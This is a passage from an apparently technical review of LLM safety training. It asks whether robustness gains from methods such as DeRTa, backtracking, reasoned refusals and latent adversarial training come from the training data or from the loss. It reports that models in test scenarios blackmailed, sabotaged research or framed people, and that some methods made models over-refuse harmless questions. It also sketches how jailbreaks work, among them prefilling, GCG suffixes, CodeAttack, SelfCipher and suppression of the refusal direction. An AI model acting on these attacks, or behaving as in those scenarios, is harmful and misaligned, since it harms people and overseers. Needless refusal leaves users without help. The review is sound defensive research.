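The comparison lacks a model trained on the same 256 requests, refusals and harmless examples but without harmful openings ($k$ always zero). Without that control, the gain could come from the openings or from ten more passes of safety training. For prefilling, the openings are the obvious explanation, since the model already gave these refusals. They are a less certain explanation for GCG, since more practice at refusing from the first word could plausibly make its suffixes less effective by itself.

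A revised version from 2025 still has no such arm, and its "no augmentation" row repeats the untouched model's scores. But it varies the maximum length of the openings while holding the loss, the requests and the refusals fixed. Against 40 prefilled tokens, openings of up to 5 tokens gave an attack success rate of 41.8%, and openings of up to 100 tokens gave 4.5%. Longer openings alone therefore account for 37 of the 52 percentage points between the untouched model and the final one. Against five prefilled tokens, the short openings did about as well as the long ones (3.0% and 2.8%). At least for prefilling, then, most of the improvement comes from the examples, and their openings have to be about as long as the attack's prefilled text.

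*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compares the same training methods with and without harmful openings in the training examples. Adding the openings made the models much more resistant to prefilling, but DPO benefited less than an SFT-based method did. The paper's explanation is that DPO is generally bad at raising the probability of preferred tokens, so models trained with it never properly learn to refuse after a harmful opening. If so, how much the new examples help depends on the loss, even among existing losses.

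### A refusal at every position

Yuan and colleagues think that harmful openings are a good idea but not enough. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses the same kind of triple and adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big]}_{\text{harmful openings}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi(\text{Sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big]}_{\text{transition loss}}$$

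The term on the left cuts the harmful response at one random point and trains the model to produce the whole refusal from there. At every position in the harmful response, the transition loss raises the probability that the next word is "Sorry". A 200-token response therefore trains the model to stop at 200 positions, compared with one for a single random cut.

The DeRTa experiments started from pretrained models so that no developer's earlier safety training would interfere. The training set had 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal from GPT-3.5 and a harmful response from a Llama model corrupted for the purpose. The control was SFT on refusals, with 6,000 safety examples because each DeRTa safety example contains two responses. This matches the number of safety responses but not their content, since the control's data has extra refusals in place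 of the harmful responses.

They also trained models with each term alone. The attacks include CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programme for the model to complete; SelfCipher, which first shows the model several harmful exchanges; CompletingAttack, which removes the chat formatting so that the model continues a text; and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by repeated mutation.

| Attack success rate on Llama-3-70B | Refusal SFT (control) | Harmful openings | Transition loss | Both |
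|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts from a website | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Black-box average** | 63.6% | 55.8% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| **White-box average** | 84.5% | 30.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% |

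The model trained with harmful openings is a better control than the one trained with 6,000 refusals, because it uses the same triples as the full method but with ordinary SFT. Compared with that control, adding the transition loss lowered the black-box average by 44.0 points and the white-box average by 27.5. Harmful openings alone lowered the white-box average by 54.0 points but the black-box average by only 7.8, and they did not help against CodeAttack or PAIR.

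The measured contribution of the openings depends on whether they are added before or after the transition loss. Against white-box attacks, they account for 54.0 of the 81.5 points gained if added before it and 5.5 if added after. The order matters less against black-box attacks, where they contribute 7.8 points in one order and 5.8 in the other.

Yuan and colleagues explain the difference by where the harm appears. CompletingAttack resembles a harmful opening, so training on such openings prepares the model for it. In CodeAttack, the model writes harmless-looking code before the harmful request becomes clear, and it must recognise the danger in a format absent from its safety training. Models trained with the transition loss do refuse late, with a refusal word after the 30th token in 22.3% of their responses. But training on harmful openings can still help against CodeAttack. The 2025 revision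 of the recovery-example paper reports a drop from 82.5% to 53.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that already had extensive safety training.

Most of these gaps are too wide for the choice of test requests to explain. CodeAttack's success rate was 60 points lower with the transition loss than with the openings, on 200 requests each. The extra benefit of combining the two terms is less certain, because PAIR and AutoDAN ran on only 50 requests each and each column reports a single training run. The drop from 36% to 24% on PAIR amounts to six requests. Human graders counted a reply as safe if it gave some information but too little to complete the harmful task. This rule could favour a model that starts to help and then stops. A stricter count, in which any harmful step was a success for the attacker, changed the results little because the model nearly always refused before giving any steps.

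Adding harmful responses to the training data might be enough, whatever the loss. To check, Yuan and colleagues trained the refusal-trained control for another pass with DPO, using refusals as the preferred responses and harmful responses as the rejected ones. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over five attacks was 57.3% for the control, 51.2% after DPO and 9.6% for DeRTa, so DPO closed only about 6 points of the 48-point gap between the control and DeRTa. On the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO didn't help against CodeAttack at all. They list one DPO learning rate for each model size and no search over others, so better tuning might have improved DPO somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have closed the remaining 42-point gap.

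### The same loss written as data

All this looks like good evidence for a new objective. But the transition loss can also be written as SFT. Take a triple whose harmful response has $L$ tokens and turn it into $L$ separate examples. In example $t$ the prompt is the request followed by the first $t-1$ tokens of the harmful response, and the whole of the target response is the word "Sorry". SFT on one such example has the loss $-\log \pi(\text{Sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$. Adding them up gives

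$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}\big([x, h_{<t}] \to \text{Sorry}\big) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi(\text{Sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

which is exactly the transition loss for that triple. With harmful responses of 200 tokens, 3,000 triples would become 600,000 one-word examples. Nothing about the loss function is new. What changes is the number of places in which the model practises refusing.

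The two approaches differ in practice. A language model computes its predictions for every position of a text in one pass, so the transition loss takes about as much computation as processing the harmful response once, while training on the expanded dataset would mean processing the same openings hundreds of times. Shuffling the one-word examples would also spread them over many training steps, so the optimiser would take a somewhat different path. Neither difference affects the quantity that training minimises, provided that every term keeps the same weight.

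Yuan and colleagues call the transition loss an "auxiliary training objective", but elsewhere they group DeRTa with methods that work through "adjustments to the training data". Both descriptions are right, depending on what counts as an example. DeRTa has a new objective if an example is a triple, but an ordinary objective and a much larger dataset if an example is a context and the next words. Two people who agree about the experiment could therefore disagree about whether to count DeRTa among the papers in which "the loss" helped.

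The rewriting works only if the loss is a sum of terms of the form $-\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{context})$, where the tokens, contexts and positive weights are all fixed before training begins. For other losses, the difference between data and objective is more than a convention. DPO's loss doesn't have this form because it pushes down the probability of the rejected response, by an amount that depends on the model's current probabilities. The circuit breaker loss doesn't have it either, because it acts on internal activations, which no choice of target tokens can specify.

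For DeRTa, it would be more useful to test how many cuts per harmful response the model needs. The harmful-openings model trains on one cut each time an example appears, while the transition loss covers all of them. A developer could test numbers in between by training on 5 or 50 random cuts per response, with plain SFT and full refusals. If attack success fell steadily as the cuts increased, the number of cuts would explain the result. If it stayed near 55.8% on black-box attacks, the explanation would have to involve the other difference, that the transition loss puts all its weight on a single word. Yuan and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

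### The price in needless refusals

DeRTa trains the model to say "Sorry" at every position, which may explain why it refuses too often. On XSTest, a benchmark with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, its over-refusal rate was 64.0%, compared with 18.8% for the control. At those rates, DeRTa's advantage doesn't count as surviving, however large it is.

Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0% on the remaining ones:

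| Llama-3-70B | Attack success rate, six attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal SFT (control) | 70.6% | 18.8% |
| DeRTa | 8.8% | 64.0% |
| DeRTa with 200 borderline examples | 13.2% | 18.0% |

At about equal over-refusal, the gap in attack success is 57.4 points instead of 61.8. The comparison is still uneven, because the control didn't get the 200 examples. They would presumably have lowered its over-refusal too, perhaps well below 18%. They probably wouldn't have lowered its attack success rate, since they teach a model to refuse less. So a control trained with the same examples would probably show that DeRTa causes more needless refusals, but it wouldn't close the gap in attack success. The 18.0% may also understate DeRTa's over-refusal, because the added examples and the test questions come from the same benchmark. A different set of borderline questions would be a better test.

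### Backtracking

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train a model to produce a special reset token when a response goes wrong and then start again. The system deletes everything before the reset, so the user sees only the new attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes reset methods as SFT that leaves the harmful segment out of the loss, often followed by DPO. This method fits that description, so its losses are standard and only its examples are unusual.

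The baselines train on the same data without backtracking. The data contains 12,260 pairs of responses for helpfulness and 1,367 for safety, and each safety pair has a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe one $y^-$. Zhang and colleagues searched the same number of settings with and without backtracking, 10 for SFT and 20 for DPO, then picked the safest model of each kind on a separate test set. This is a better control than most in this literature. The plain SFT baseline can't use the unsafe responses, but the DPO baseline uses both responses in every pair.

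In the backtracking version of SFT, the model sees the start of the unsafe response and learns to reset and write the safe one. The DPO version rearranges the pairs. Write $p$ for the start of the unsafe response and $\rho$ for the reset token. The preferred response is now $p\,\rho\,y^+$ and the rejected one is still $y^-$, which also begins with $p$. Because DPO compares the two log-probabilities by subtraction, the contribution of the shared opening cancels:

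$$\Delta(p\,\rho\,y^+) - \Delta(y^-) = \Delta(\rho\,y^+ \mid p) - \Delta(y^-_{\text{rest}} \mid p)$$

The comparison is then between resetting and carrying on after the harmful opening. Ordinary DPO on $y^+$ and $y^-$ compares whole responses that usually differ from the first word, so it can satisfy its objective by changing only the opening. This may be why DPO did so little in the DeRTa comparison. A second kind of pair teaches the model not to reset from a safe response into an unsafe one.

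| Attack success rate on Llama-3-8B | Plain SFT | Backtracking SFT | Plain SFT + DPO | Backtracking SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.6% | 25.2% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 60.5% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 86.5% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG adapted to prevent resets | 68.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

Against GCG, the new examples alone give a 5-point improvement and DPO alone gives 3, but together they give 49. In DeRTa's white-box results, by contrast, either term alone would have given most of the improvement. The difference seems to come from how often the model resets. On harmful requests with no attack, the Llama model reset 0.2% of the time after SFT and 49.9% after DPO. Prefilling is the exception, because the attack itself supplies the kind of opening that SFT taught the model to reset from.

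Adding more of the old kind of safety data doesn't seem to be a substitute. In preliminary runs, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of safety examples from a tenth to half, and the models became much less helpful without becoming meaningfully safer.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the reset itself. Lowering the reset token's score enough to make resets much rarer about doubled the rate of unsafe responses without an attack, from 1.5%. The plain DPO model's rate was 5.2%, so some of the improvement seems to remain even when the model seldom resets. The obvious missing comparison is a model trained on the same rearranged pairs without a reset token, which would break off and refuse, leaving the partial response visible. It's also unclear whether backtracking makes the model refuse too often. The backtracking Llama model scored slightly higher than the baseline on a general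 test of helpfulness (7.12 against 6.68 out of 10) and almost never reset on harmless tasks, but the paper doesn't report a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A model that resets can still comply with a harmful request when it starts again. Under the AutoDAN attack, the Llama model reset in 84.5% of its responses, yet the attack succeeded 37.0% of the time. Even if the 15.5% of responses without a reset were all harmful, at least 21.5% of all responses must have been harmful after a reset. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, which requires neither a new loss nor new examples.

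## How much robustness comes from rewriting the training responses?

Recovery examples and backtracking both teach a model to stop partway through a harmful response. A developer can also write responses that are better from the first word, without changing the prompts or the SFT loss. Several teams have done something close to this, and their results indicate how large an effect the data can have when the objective stays the same.

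Earlier work mostly varied the amount of safety data, as Touvron and colleagues did for Llama 2. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version, training the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus up to 7,774 safety examples, which were harmful prompts paired with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmfulness score was 63.3% with no safety examples, about 22% with 1,000, about 7% with 5,000 and 3.3% with all 7,774. The first thousand examples lowered the score by 42 points and the last 2,774 by only about three, so more examples of the same kind soon stop helping much.

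### Refusals that come with reasons

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, took 5,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and generated new responses that work through a set of safety policies before answering. They used copies of Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, for every step. One copy listed what the user might be trying to do. Two copies then took turns correcting and extending the reasoning, for up to three rounds or until one agreed with the other. A final copy removed repetitive or misleading steps, cutting the reasoning from about 900 tokens to 600, and wrote the response. The team processed 5,000 general prompts in a similar way so that a model trained on the data would stay useful.

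They then ran SFT on two much smaller models, once with these reasoned responses and once with the datasets' original ones. They tested the resulting models by putting 313 harmful requests into 12 fixed jailbreak templates.

| | Untouched model | SFT, original responses | SFT, reasoned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, attack success rate | 48.9% | 33.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 1.2% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
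| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success rate | 27.2% | 40.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | 0.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

The data effect is about 16 points on Mistral and −13 on Qwen with the original responses, and about 43 and 23 with the reasoned responses. The loss is the same throughout, and the prompts appear to be too, though the paper only implies this. On Qwen, then, whether safety training helps or hurts depends on which responses are used.

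On Mistral, the model trained on reasoned responses also refused fewer harmless questions, so extra caution doesn't explain its improvement. On Qwen, it refused 4.4 points more of them. That increase is small compared with the 36-point drop in attack success, but it means the two Qwen runs aren't quite equal in over-refusal.

The two sets of responses differ in more than their reasoning. A far larger model wrote the new ones, and they are probably several times longer, so each example trains the student on more tokens. A run with short refusals from Mixtral 8x22B would separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of using a larger model, but the paper doesn't report one. In another run, a single copy of Mixtral wrote the reasoning without discussion. The resulting models were about as safe as those trained on responses from the discussion, but refused many more harmless questions.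 So the discussion seems to reduce over-refusal, while the robustness seems to come from something both sets of reasoned responses share.

The Qwen control may also be unreliable. SFT on the original responses cut Qwen's score on a general knowledge test from 75.8% to 55.7%, and even with the reasoned responses the score fell to 60.5%. Training that lowers the score by about 20 points is probably too aggressive. Gentler settings might have preserved more of Qwen's existing safety training, which would make the gap between the two runs smaller.

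Kumarage and colleagues also continued training the Mistral model with DPO, which lowered its attack success rate only from 6.0% to 5.1%. With the same DPO loss, the choice of rejected responses had a much bigger effect on over-refusal. Over-refusal was as high as 48.2% when they sampled both responses in each pair from the model in the usual way, but 19.3% when they produced the rejected response by first giving the model a misleading belief.

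### Drafting the answer before checking it

When reasoning about a jailbreak prompt doesn't reveal its purpose, drafting an answer often does. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, with a method called Answer-Then-Check. Each training response begins with a short summary of the answer the user wants, even if that answer is harmful. It then checks the summary against safety policies and ends with either a full answer or a refusal. The user sees only the ending. The team generated the harmful answers with an uncensored model because most chat models decline to write them.

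The baseline is SFT on WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, with responses mostly from GPT-3.5. One Answer-Then-Check run uses only 63,000 examples with WildJailbreak prompts. The full run adds 17,000 examples with prompts from the attacks PAIR, PAP (which uses persuasion) and GPTFuzzer (which mutates jailbreak templates written by people). The tests also include TAP (which searches a tree of possible prompts) and ReNeLLM (which rewrites a request and hides it in a scenario), neither of which appears in the training data.

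| Attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B | Untouched model | SFT, 262,000 examples | Answer-Then-Check, 63,000 | Answer-Then-Check, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 89.1% | 72.2% | 54.3% | 28.1% |
| GPTFuzzer | 80.8% | 1.0% | 30.7% | 2.2% |
| TAP | 83.1% | 59.4% | 25.6% | 14.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 91.4% | 45.1% | 26.2% | 15.3% |
| **Average of eight tests** | 68.7% | 35.1% | 24.5% | 10.5% |

Training on the 63,000 new examples did 10.6 points better on average than training on the 262,000 originals. The smaller run did far worse against GPTFuzzer, although Cao and colleagues write in their appendix that it did better against every attack.

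The two runs share a starting model, loss, learning rate, number of passes through the data and source of prompts, but they don't use the same set of prompts. The team kept a harmful prompt only if a safety classifier labelled the uncensored model's answer unsafe, and a harmless prompt only if it labelled the answer safe. This filter probably removes a lot of mislabelled examples, which would help any training method. The smaller run takes about a quarter as many training steps, so extra training can't explain its advantage. The paper doesn't include SFT on the same 63,000 prompts with their GPT-3.5 responses, which would show how much the rewriting contributes by itself.

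New prompts helped about as much as new responses. With Llama Guard as the judge, switching from the original data to the 63,000 examples lowered average attack success by 10.6 points, and adding the 17,000 lowered it by another 14.0. With HarmBench's classifier, the reductions were 9.3 and 7.6 points. The added examples also lowered the success rates of TAP and ReNeLLM by about 11 points each, so the model did more than learn to recognise three attacks. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 30.7% to 2.2%, although only 779 of the 80,000 examples came from GPTFuzzer. A paper that adds even a few hundred prompts of the right kind along with a new loss could easily attribute their effect to the loss.

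Another of their baselines is closer to a matched control. The team took the queries from their full dataset and wrote responses that check the prompt for safety without drafting an answer first. This was their version of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about safety policies. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average attack success rate was about 10% across PAP and a set of PAIR prompts developed against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 6.7% for Answer-Then-Check and 39.6% for SFT on the WildJailbreak originals. So drafting the answer first accounts for only about 3 points of the improvement. The other 30 come from the explicit safety reasoning and better set of prompts that the two new datasets share.

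Cao and colleagues also report that 500 examples work about as well as all 80,000, but they tested this under favourable conditions. The small runs made 15 passes through the data instead of 2, with smaller batches, and were tested on four settings instead of eight. Two of those four were PAP and PAIR prompts, and a random 500 examples from the full set would include about 100 with prompts from those attacks. The result shows that a few hundred examples can teach the format of the response, but it is weaker evidence that they can teach resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

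A model that drafts and checks also uses more computation when it answers. On a set of harmless mathematics problems, Qwen's average response grew from 550 tokens to 911, though a variant with 1,000 ordinary examples mixed in learned to skip the check on such problems. Extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. When the team instructed two models that already reason at length to check for safety first, DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers to 24.0% of the same PAP and PAIR prompts, and o4-mini to 19.8%. The comparison is loose because those are different models.

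The protection also depends partly on the draft being there. When the team appended an empty draft to the PAIR prompts, as though the model had already written it, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 10.2% to 21.7%. That is still well below the 55.3% for SFT on the WildJailbreak originals, even though that model was attacked without the empty draft.

### Better responses from the same model

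In both projects a much larger model wrote the responses, so the student may simply have picked up some of the larger model's judgement. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that a stronger teacher isn't necessary. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples that the same model had written and revised.

The tests put the model in charge of a fictional task and gave it an opportunity to pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They did not cover jailbreaks. The untouched model did such things 22% of the time.

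The team first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained on responses in which the model behaves well, but this barely helped. They then sampled new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set.

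| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, plain good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

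The gap between 15% and 3% is a fairly clean measure of the effect of better responses. The team filtered bad behaviour out of both datasets, so differences in the action taken don't explain the gap. Dataset size doesn't explain it either, because cutting each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results.

The last two rows use a different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice, such as whether to let automated defences act on a power grid without human approval. Claude drafts a response, then rereads it alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrites it. Almost all the benefit of this dataset came from rewriting the responses. Leaving out that step raised misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 19%, nearly the level of the model without this training. Leaving out an earlier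 step that improved the prompts raised it only to 2%.

Training on the advice data also improved behaviour outside the original test. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated assessment that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, while the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score, ahead of the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The two datasets would have seemed equally good on the original test alone. Developers could overestimate a training objective in the same way when the training examples resemble the attacks in the evaluation.

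They also trained on documents instead of conversations, including invented articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and then did a small amount of ordinary chat training. In another set of runs, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The baseline skipped the documents, so some of the 46-point drop could come from extra training on any well-written text. But the type of document also mattered, since articles in the style of ordinary web pages worked better than the other types they tried. When they turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model remembered the constitution less accurately.

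### Choosing which examples to use

Choosing among existing examples seems to matter less than rewriting them. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations each one produced in Mistral-7B. Many prompts that look different to a reader produce similar activations, so the team picked prompts whose activations were as far apart as possible and compared this with random selection.

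The spread-out and random versions used the same model, the same harmless examples and the same number of jailbreak prompts, between 50 and 100. On 2,000 queries from WildJailbreak, 100 spread-out prompts produced 498 explicit refusals and 100 random prompts produced 461. That difference of 37 was the largest in 12 comparisons, and the smallest was 5. A difference of 37 is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. The spread-out prompts produced more refusals in all 12 comparisons, which suggests a real but small effect, though the comparisons aren't independent experiments.

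Doubling the number of random prompts from 50 to 100 had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 461. Most of that increase came from the first ten extra prompts, which tripled the count to 376. When ten prompts can change the count this much, a difference of 20 or 30 refusals is hard to trust without repeated runs.

The choice of safety examples may have a delayed effect. Hsiung and colleagues trained three models, each on 5,000 safety examples that were very similar to the data a customer might later use for fine-tuning, very dissimilar to it, or random. At first the models were about equally safe, with harmfulness scores of 7.0%, 6.7% and 6.7%. After further training on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, the score was 44.7% for the model trained on similar examples and 39.7% for the one trained on dissimilar examples. When some safety examples were mixed into the later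 training, the scores were 27.7% for the similar examples and 17.3% for the dissimilar ones.

This pattern didn't always hold. With 1,000 safety examples, the random subset did worst after training on Alpaca, 8 points behind the similar subset, although it should have fallen between the similar and dissimilar ones. After training on 100 deliberately harmful examples, the model with 5,000 dissimilar safety examples did slightly worse than the one with similar examples. Noise could explain much of the difference. Still, a team that claims the safety effect of its new loss survives later fine-tuning should train its control on the same examples, because the effects of two equally large and initially equally effective sets may not last equally well.

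### When a new objective comes with new responses

Suppose a paper proposes a new loss, uses it to train a model on carefully reasoned responses, and compares the result with SFT on the ordinary responses from a public dataset. Even if the prompts and the number of examples are identical, the reported gain combines the effect of the better responses with that of the loss. In the experiments of Kumarage and colleagues, the better responses alone produced a gain of 27 points on Mistral and 36 on Qwen, so a new loss that had no effect would still appear to produce a gain of that size. Circuit breakers' gain over the released Llama 3 model was of a similar size, though with different attacks. A matched-data control therefore has to use the same prompts and the same responses, word for word where the loss allows it.

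Better responses can also make the ordinary loss look better than it is. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used slang, role-play and persuasion to rewrite the 4,994 harmful requests in the circuit-breaker dataset. They also wrote refusals that first summarise what the user wants and name the kind of harm involved. They report that plain SFT on this data brought attack success close to zero and did better than the released circuit-breaker model. But that model was not trained on the rewritten requests or the reasoned refusals, and it might have improved just as much with them, so the comparison doesn't show that the circuit-breaker loss adds nothing.

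SFT on reasoned responses lowered attack success to 6.0%, so no objective can improve on it by more than 6 points on that test. A loss that looks valuable when the model is trained on short refusals could therefore look useless when it is trained on reasoned responses. But the test uses fixed templates, which are fairly easy attacks. PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model, still succeeded 28.1% of the time against the full Answer-Then-Check version of Qwen, so a test with adaptive attacks would leave more room to measure the benefit of a better objective.

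## Does adversarial training beat refusal training on the same prompts?

GCG and PAIR search for wording that still works against a particular model, so they are hard to stop with a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training runs a similar search during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. In the experiments with a matched-data control, it usually did better than refusal training on the same requests, but the margin depended heavily on what the researchers meant by "refusal training". On Llama-3-8B, the refusal-training control accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in one paper and almost none in another.

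### Four places to attack a model

Adversarial training nests one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the change $\delta$ to the input, within a permitted set $T(x)$, that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to bring the loss down despite that change. With language models, developers usually aim the inner step at a particular harmful response $h$. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $r$, training then looks like this:

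$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in T(x)} -\log \pi(h \mid x + \delta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log \pi(r \mid x + \delta^*)}_{\text{toward the refusal}} \; \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - \pi(h \mid x + \delta^*)\big)}_{\text{away from the harmful response}}$$

The methods differ mainly in what $\delta$ may change. In R2D2, released with the HarmBench benchmark, $\delta$ changes the prompt text. The developers run a few steps of GCG on the current model to find a suffix that makes the harmful response more likely, then train the model to refuse the request with that suffix attached. This is slow because GCG has to try hundreds of candidate suffixes at every step.

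*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so an attack can follow the gradient directly. Finding an attack takes ten gradient steps, and a whole training run takes at least 299 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2. The paper proposes two losses, CAT and CAPO. CAT combines toward and away terms much like those above with ordinary training on harmless conversations, while CAPO is based on preference pairs.

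Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same kind of search to the model's internal activations. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's token positions, and limit the size of the change separately for each layer.

ReFAT, the method in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, needs no search at all. It takes the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests, scales it to a vector $u$ of length one, and removes that direction from an activation $a$:

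$$a' = a - (u^\top a)\,u$$

ReFAT uses this direction because quite different jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing it. When the ReFAT paper restored the activation along $u$ to its usual value for harmful requests, prompts that had jailbroken the model mostly stopped working. During training, ReFAT recomputes $u$ every four steps because the direction changes as the model does.

Setting $\delta = 0$, or skipping the removal in ReFAT, gives an obvious matched-data control.

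(R2D2 is a borderline case between data and objective. Its attacks are ordinary text, so a developer could save the suffixes and add them to an SFT dataset. Saved suffixes would not adapt to the model as it learns, which is why Xhonneux and colleagues treat that kind of augmentation as a separate approach. Perturbed embeddings and activations generally correspond to no text, so nobody could turn those attacks into ordinary examples.)

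### Latent adversarial training against its control

Sheshadri and colleagues made their own triples, generating the harmful requests with Mistral-7B, the harmful responses with the chat model Zephyr-7B, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The control keeps both the toward term and the away term. The rates below for the two trained models are averages over three seeds. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based search for trigger words. The many-shot attack, combined here with GCG, puts a long series of examples of compliance before the request.

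| Attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Starting model | Refusal training (control) | LAT | Data's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 84% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 93% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 80% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% | below 0% |
| **Average** | 21.8% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 74% |

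The control accounts for 15.8 points of the 18.8-point drop in GCG's success rate, and attacking the model during training accounts for the other 3.0. But the control left at most 3.9 points for any other method to remove, so this split is weaker evidence for the data view than it looks. Of the attacks that still succeed against the control, LAT prevents about three quarters of the GCG attacks and about half of the prefilling attacks.

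The gap between the control and LAT is almost eight standard errors for PAIR, but only about 2.5 for GCG and for prefilling. With three runs of each model, a gap must exceed at least 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level, because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. The PAIR result is therefore solid. The GCG and prefilling results would be weak evidence on their own, but LAT did better than the control on all five attacks.

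LAT barely increased over-refusal, at least on the team's own test. GPT-4 wrote harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the control answered all of them while the LAT model answered 99.8%. But LAT lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%.

On Llama-2 the picture is rather different:

| Attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Starting model | Refusal training (control) | With R2D2 | With embedding attacks | With embedding and latent attacks |
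|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| **Average of the same five attacks** | 18.2% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Passes through the network, relative to the control | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Here the data accounts for only 5.2 of the 16.9 points, or 31%, possibly because Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals itself and so had little to learn from them. The team also used different methods to preserve the two models' ordinary abilities. For Llama-2, they mixed in SFT on harmless conversations, while for Llama-3 they penalised any change in the model's predictions on those conversations, which they found worked better.

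The Llama-2 control also varied widely between runs of the same recipe. Its standard error for GCG is 10.4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. The five gaps between the control and LAT are mostly larger than on Llama-3, but because of this variation, none is more than about two standard errors. A paper that trained this control only once could have reported a very different effect of the training objective.

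Despite its name, LAT perturbs embeddings as well as latent activations. On Llama-2, perturbing the embeddings alone gives 11.0 of the 11.7 points that the full method gains over the control. Perturbing the activations as well adds 0.6 points on average, and the difference exceeds two standard errors only for GCG. Llama-3 had no embedding-only run, so how its 5.0-point gain divides between embeddings and activations is unknown.

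Sheshadri and colleagues varied the goal of the latent attack on Llama-3. In the untargeted version, the perturbation only makes the refusal less likely and doesn't push towards a harmful response. Training against this version worked about as well as training against the targeted one, or slightly worse, on most attacks, but much worse on prefilling and GCG. So the harmful responses in the dataset help both in the loss and in finding the attack.

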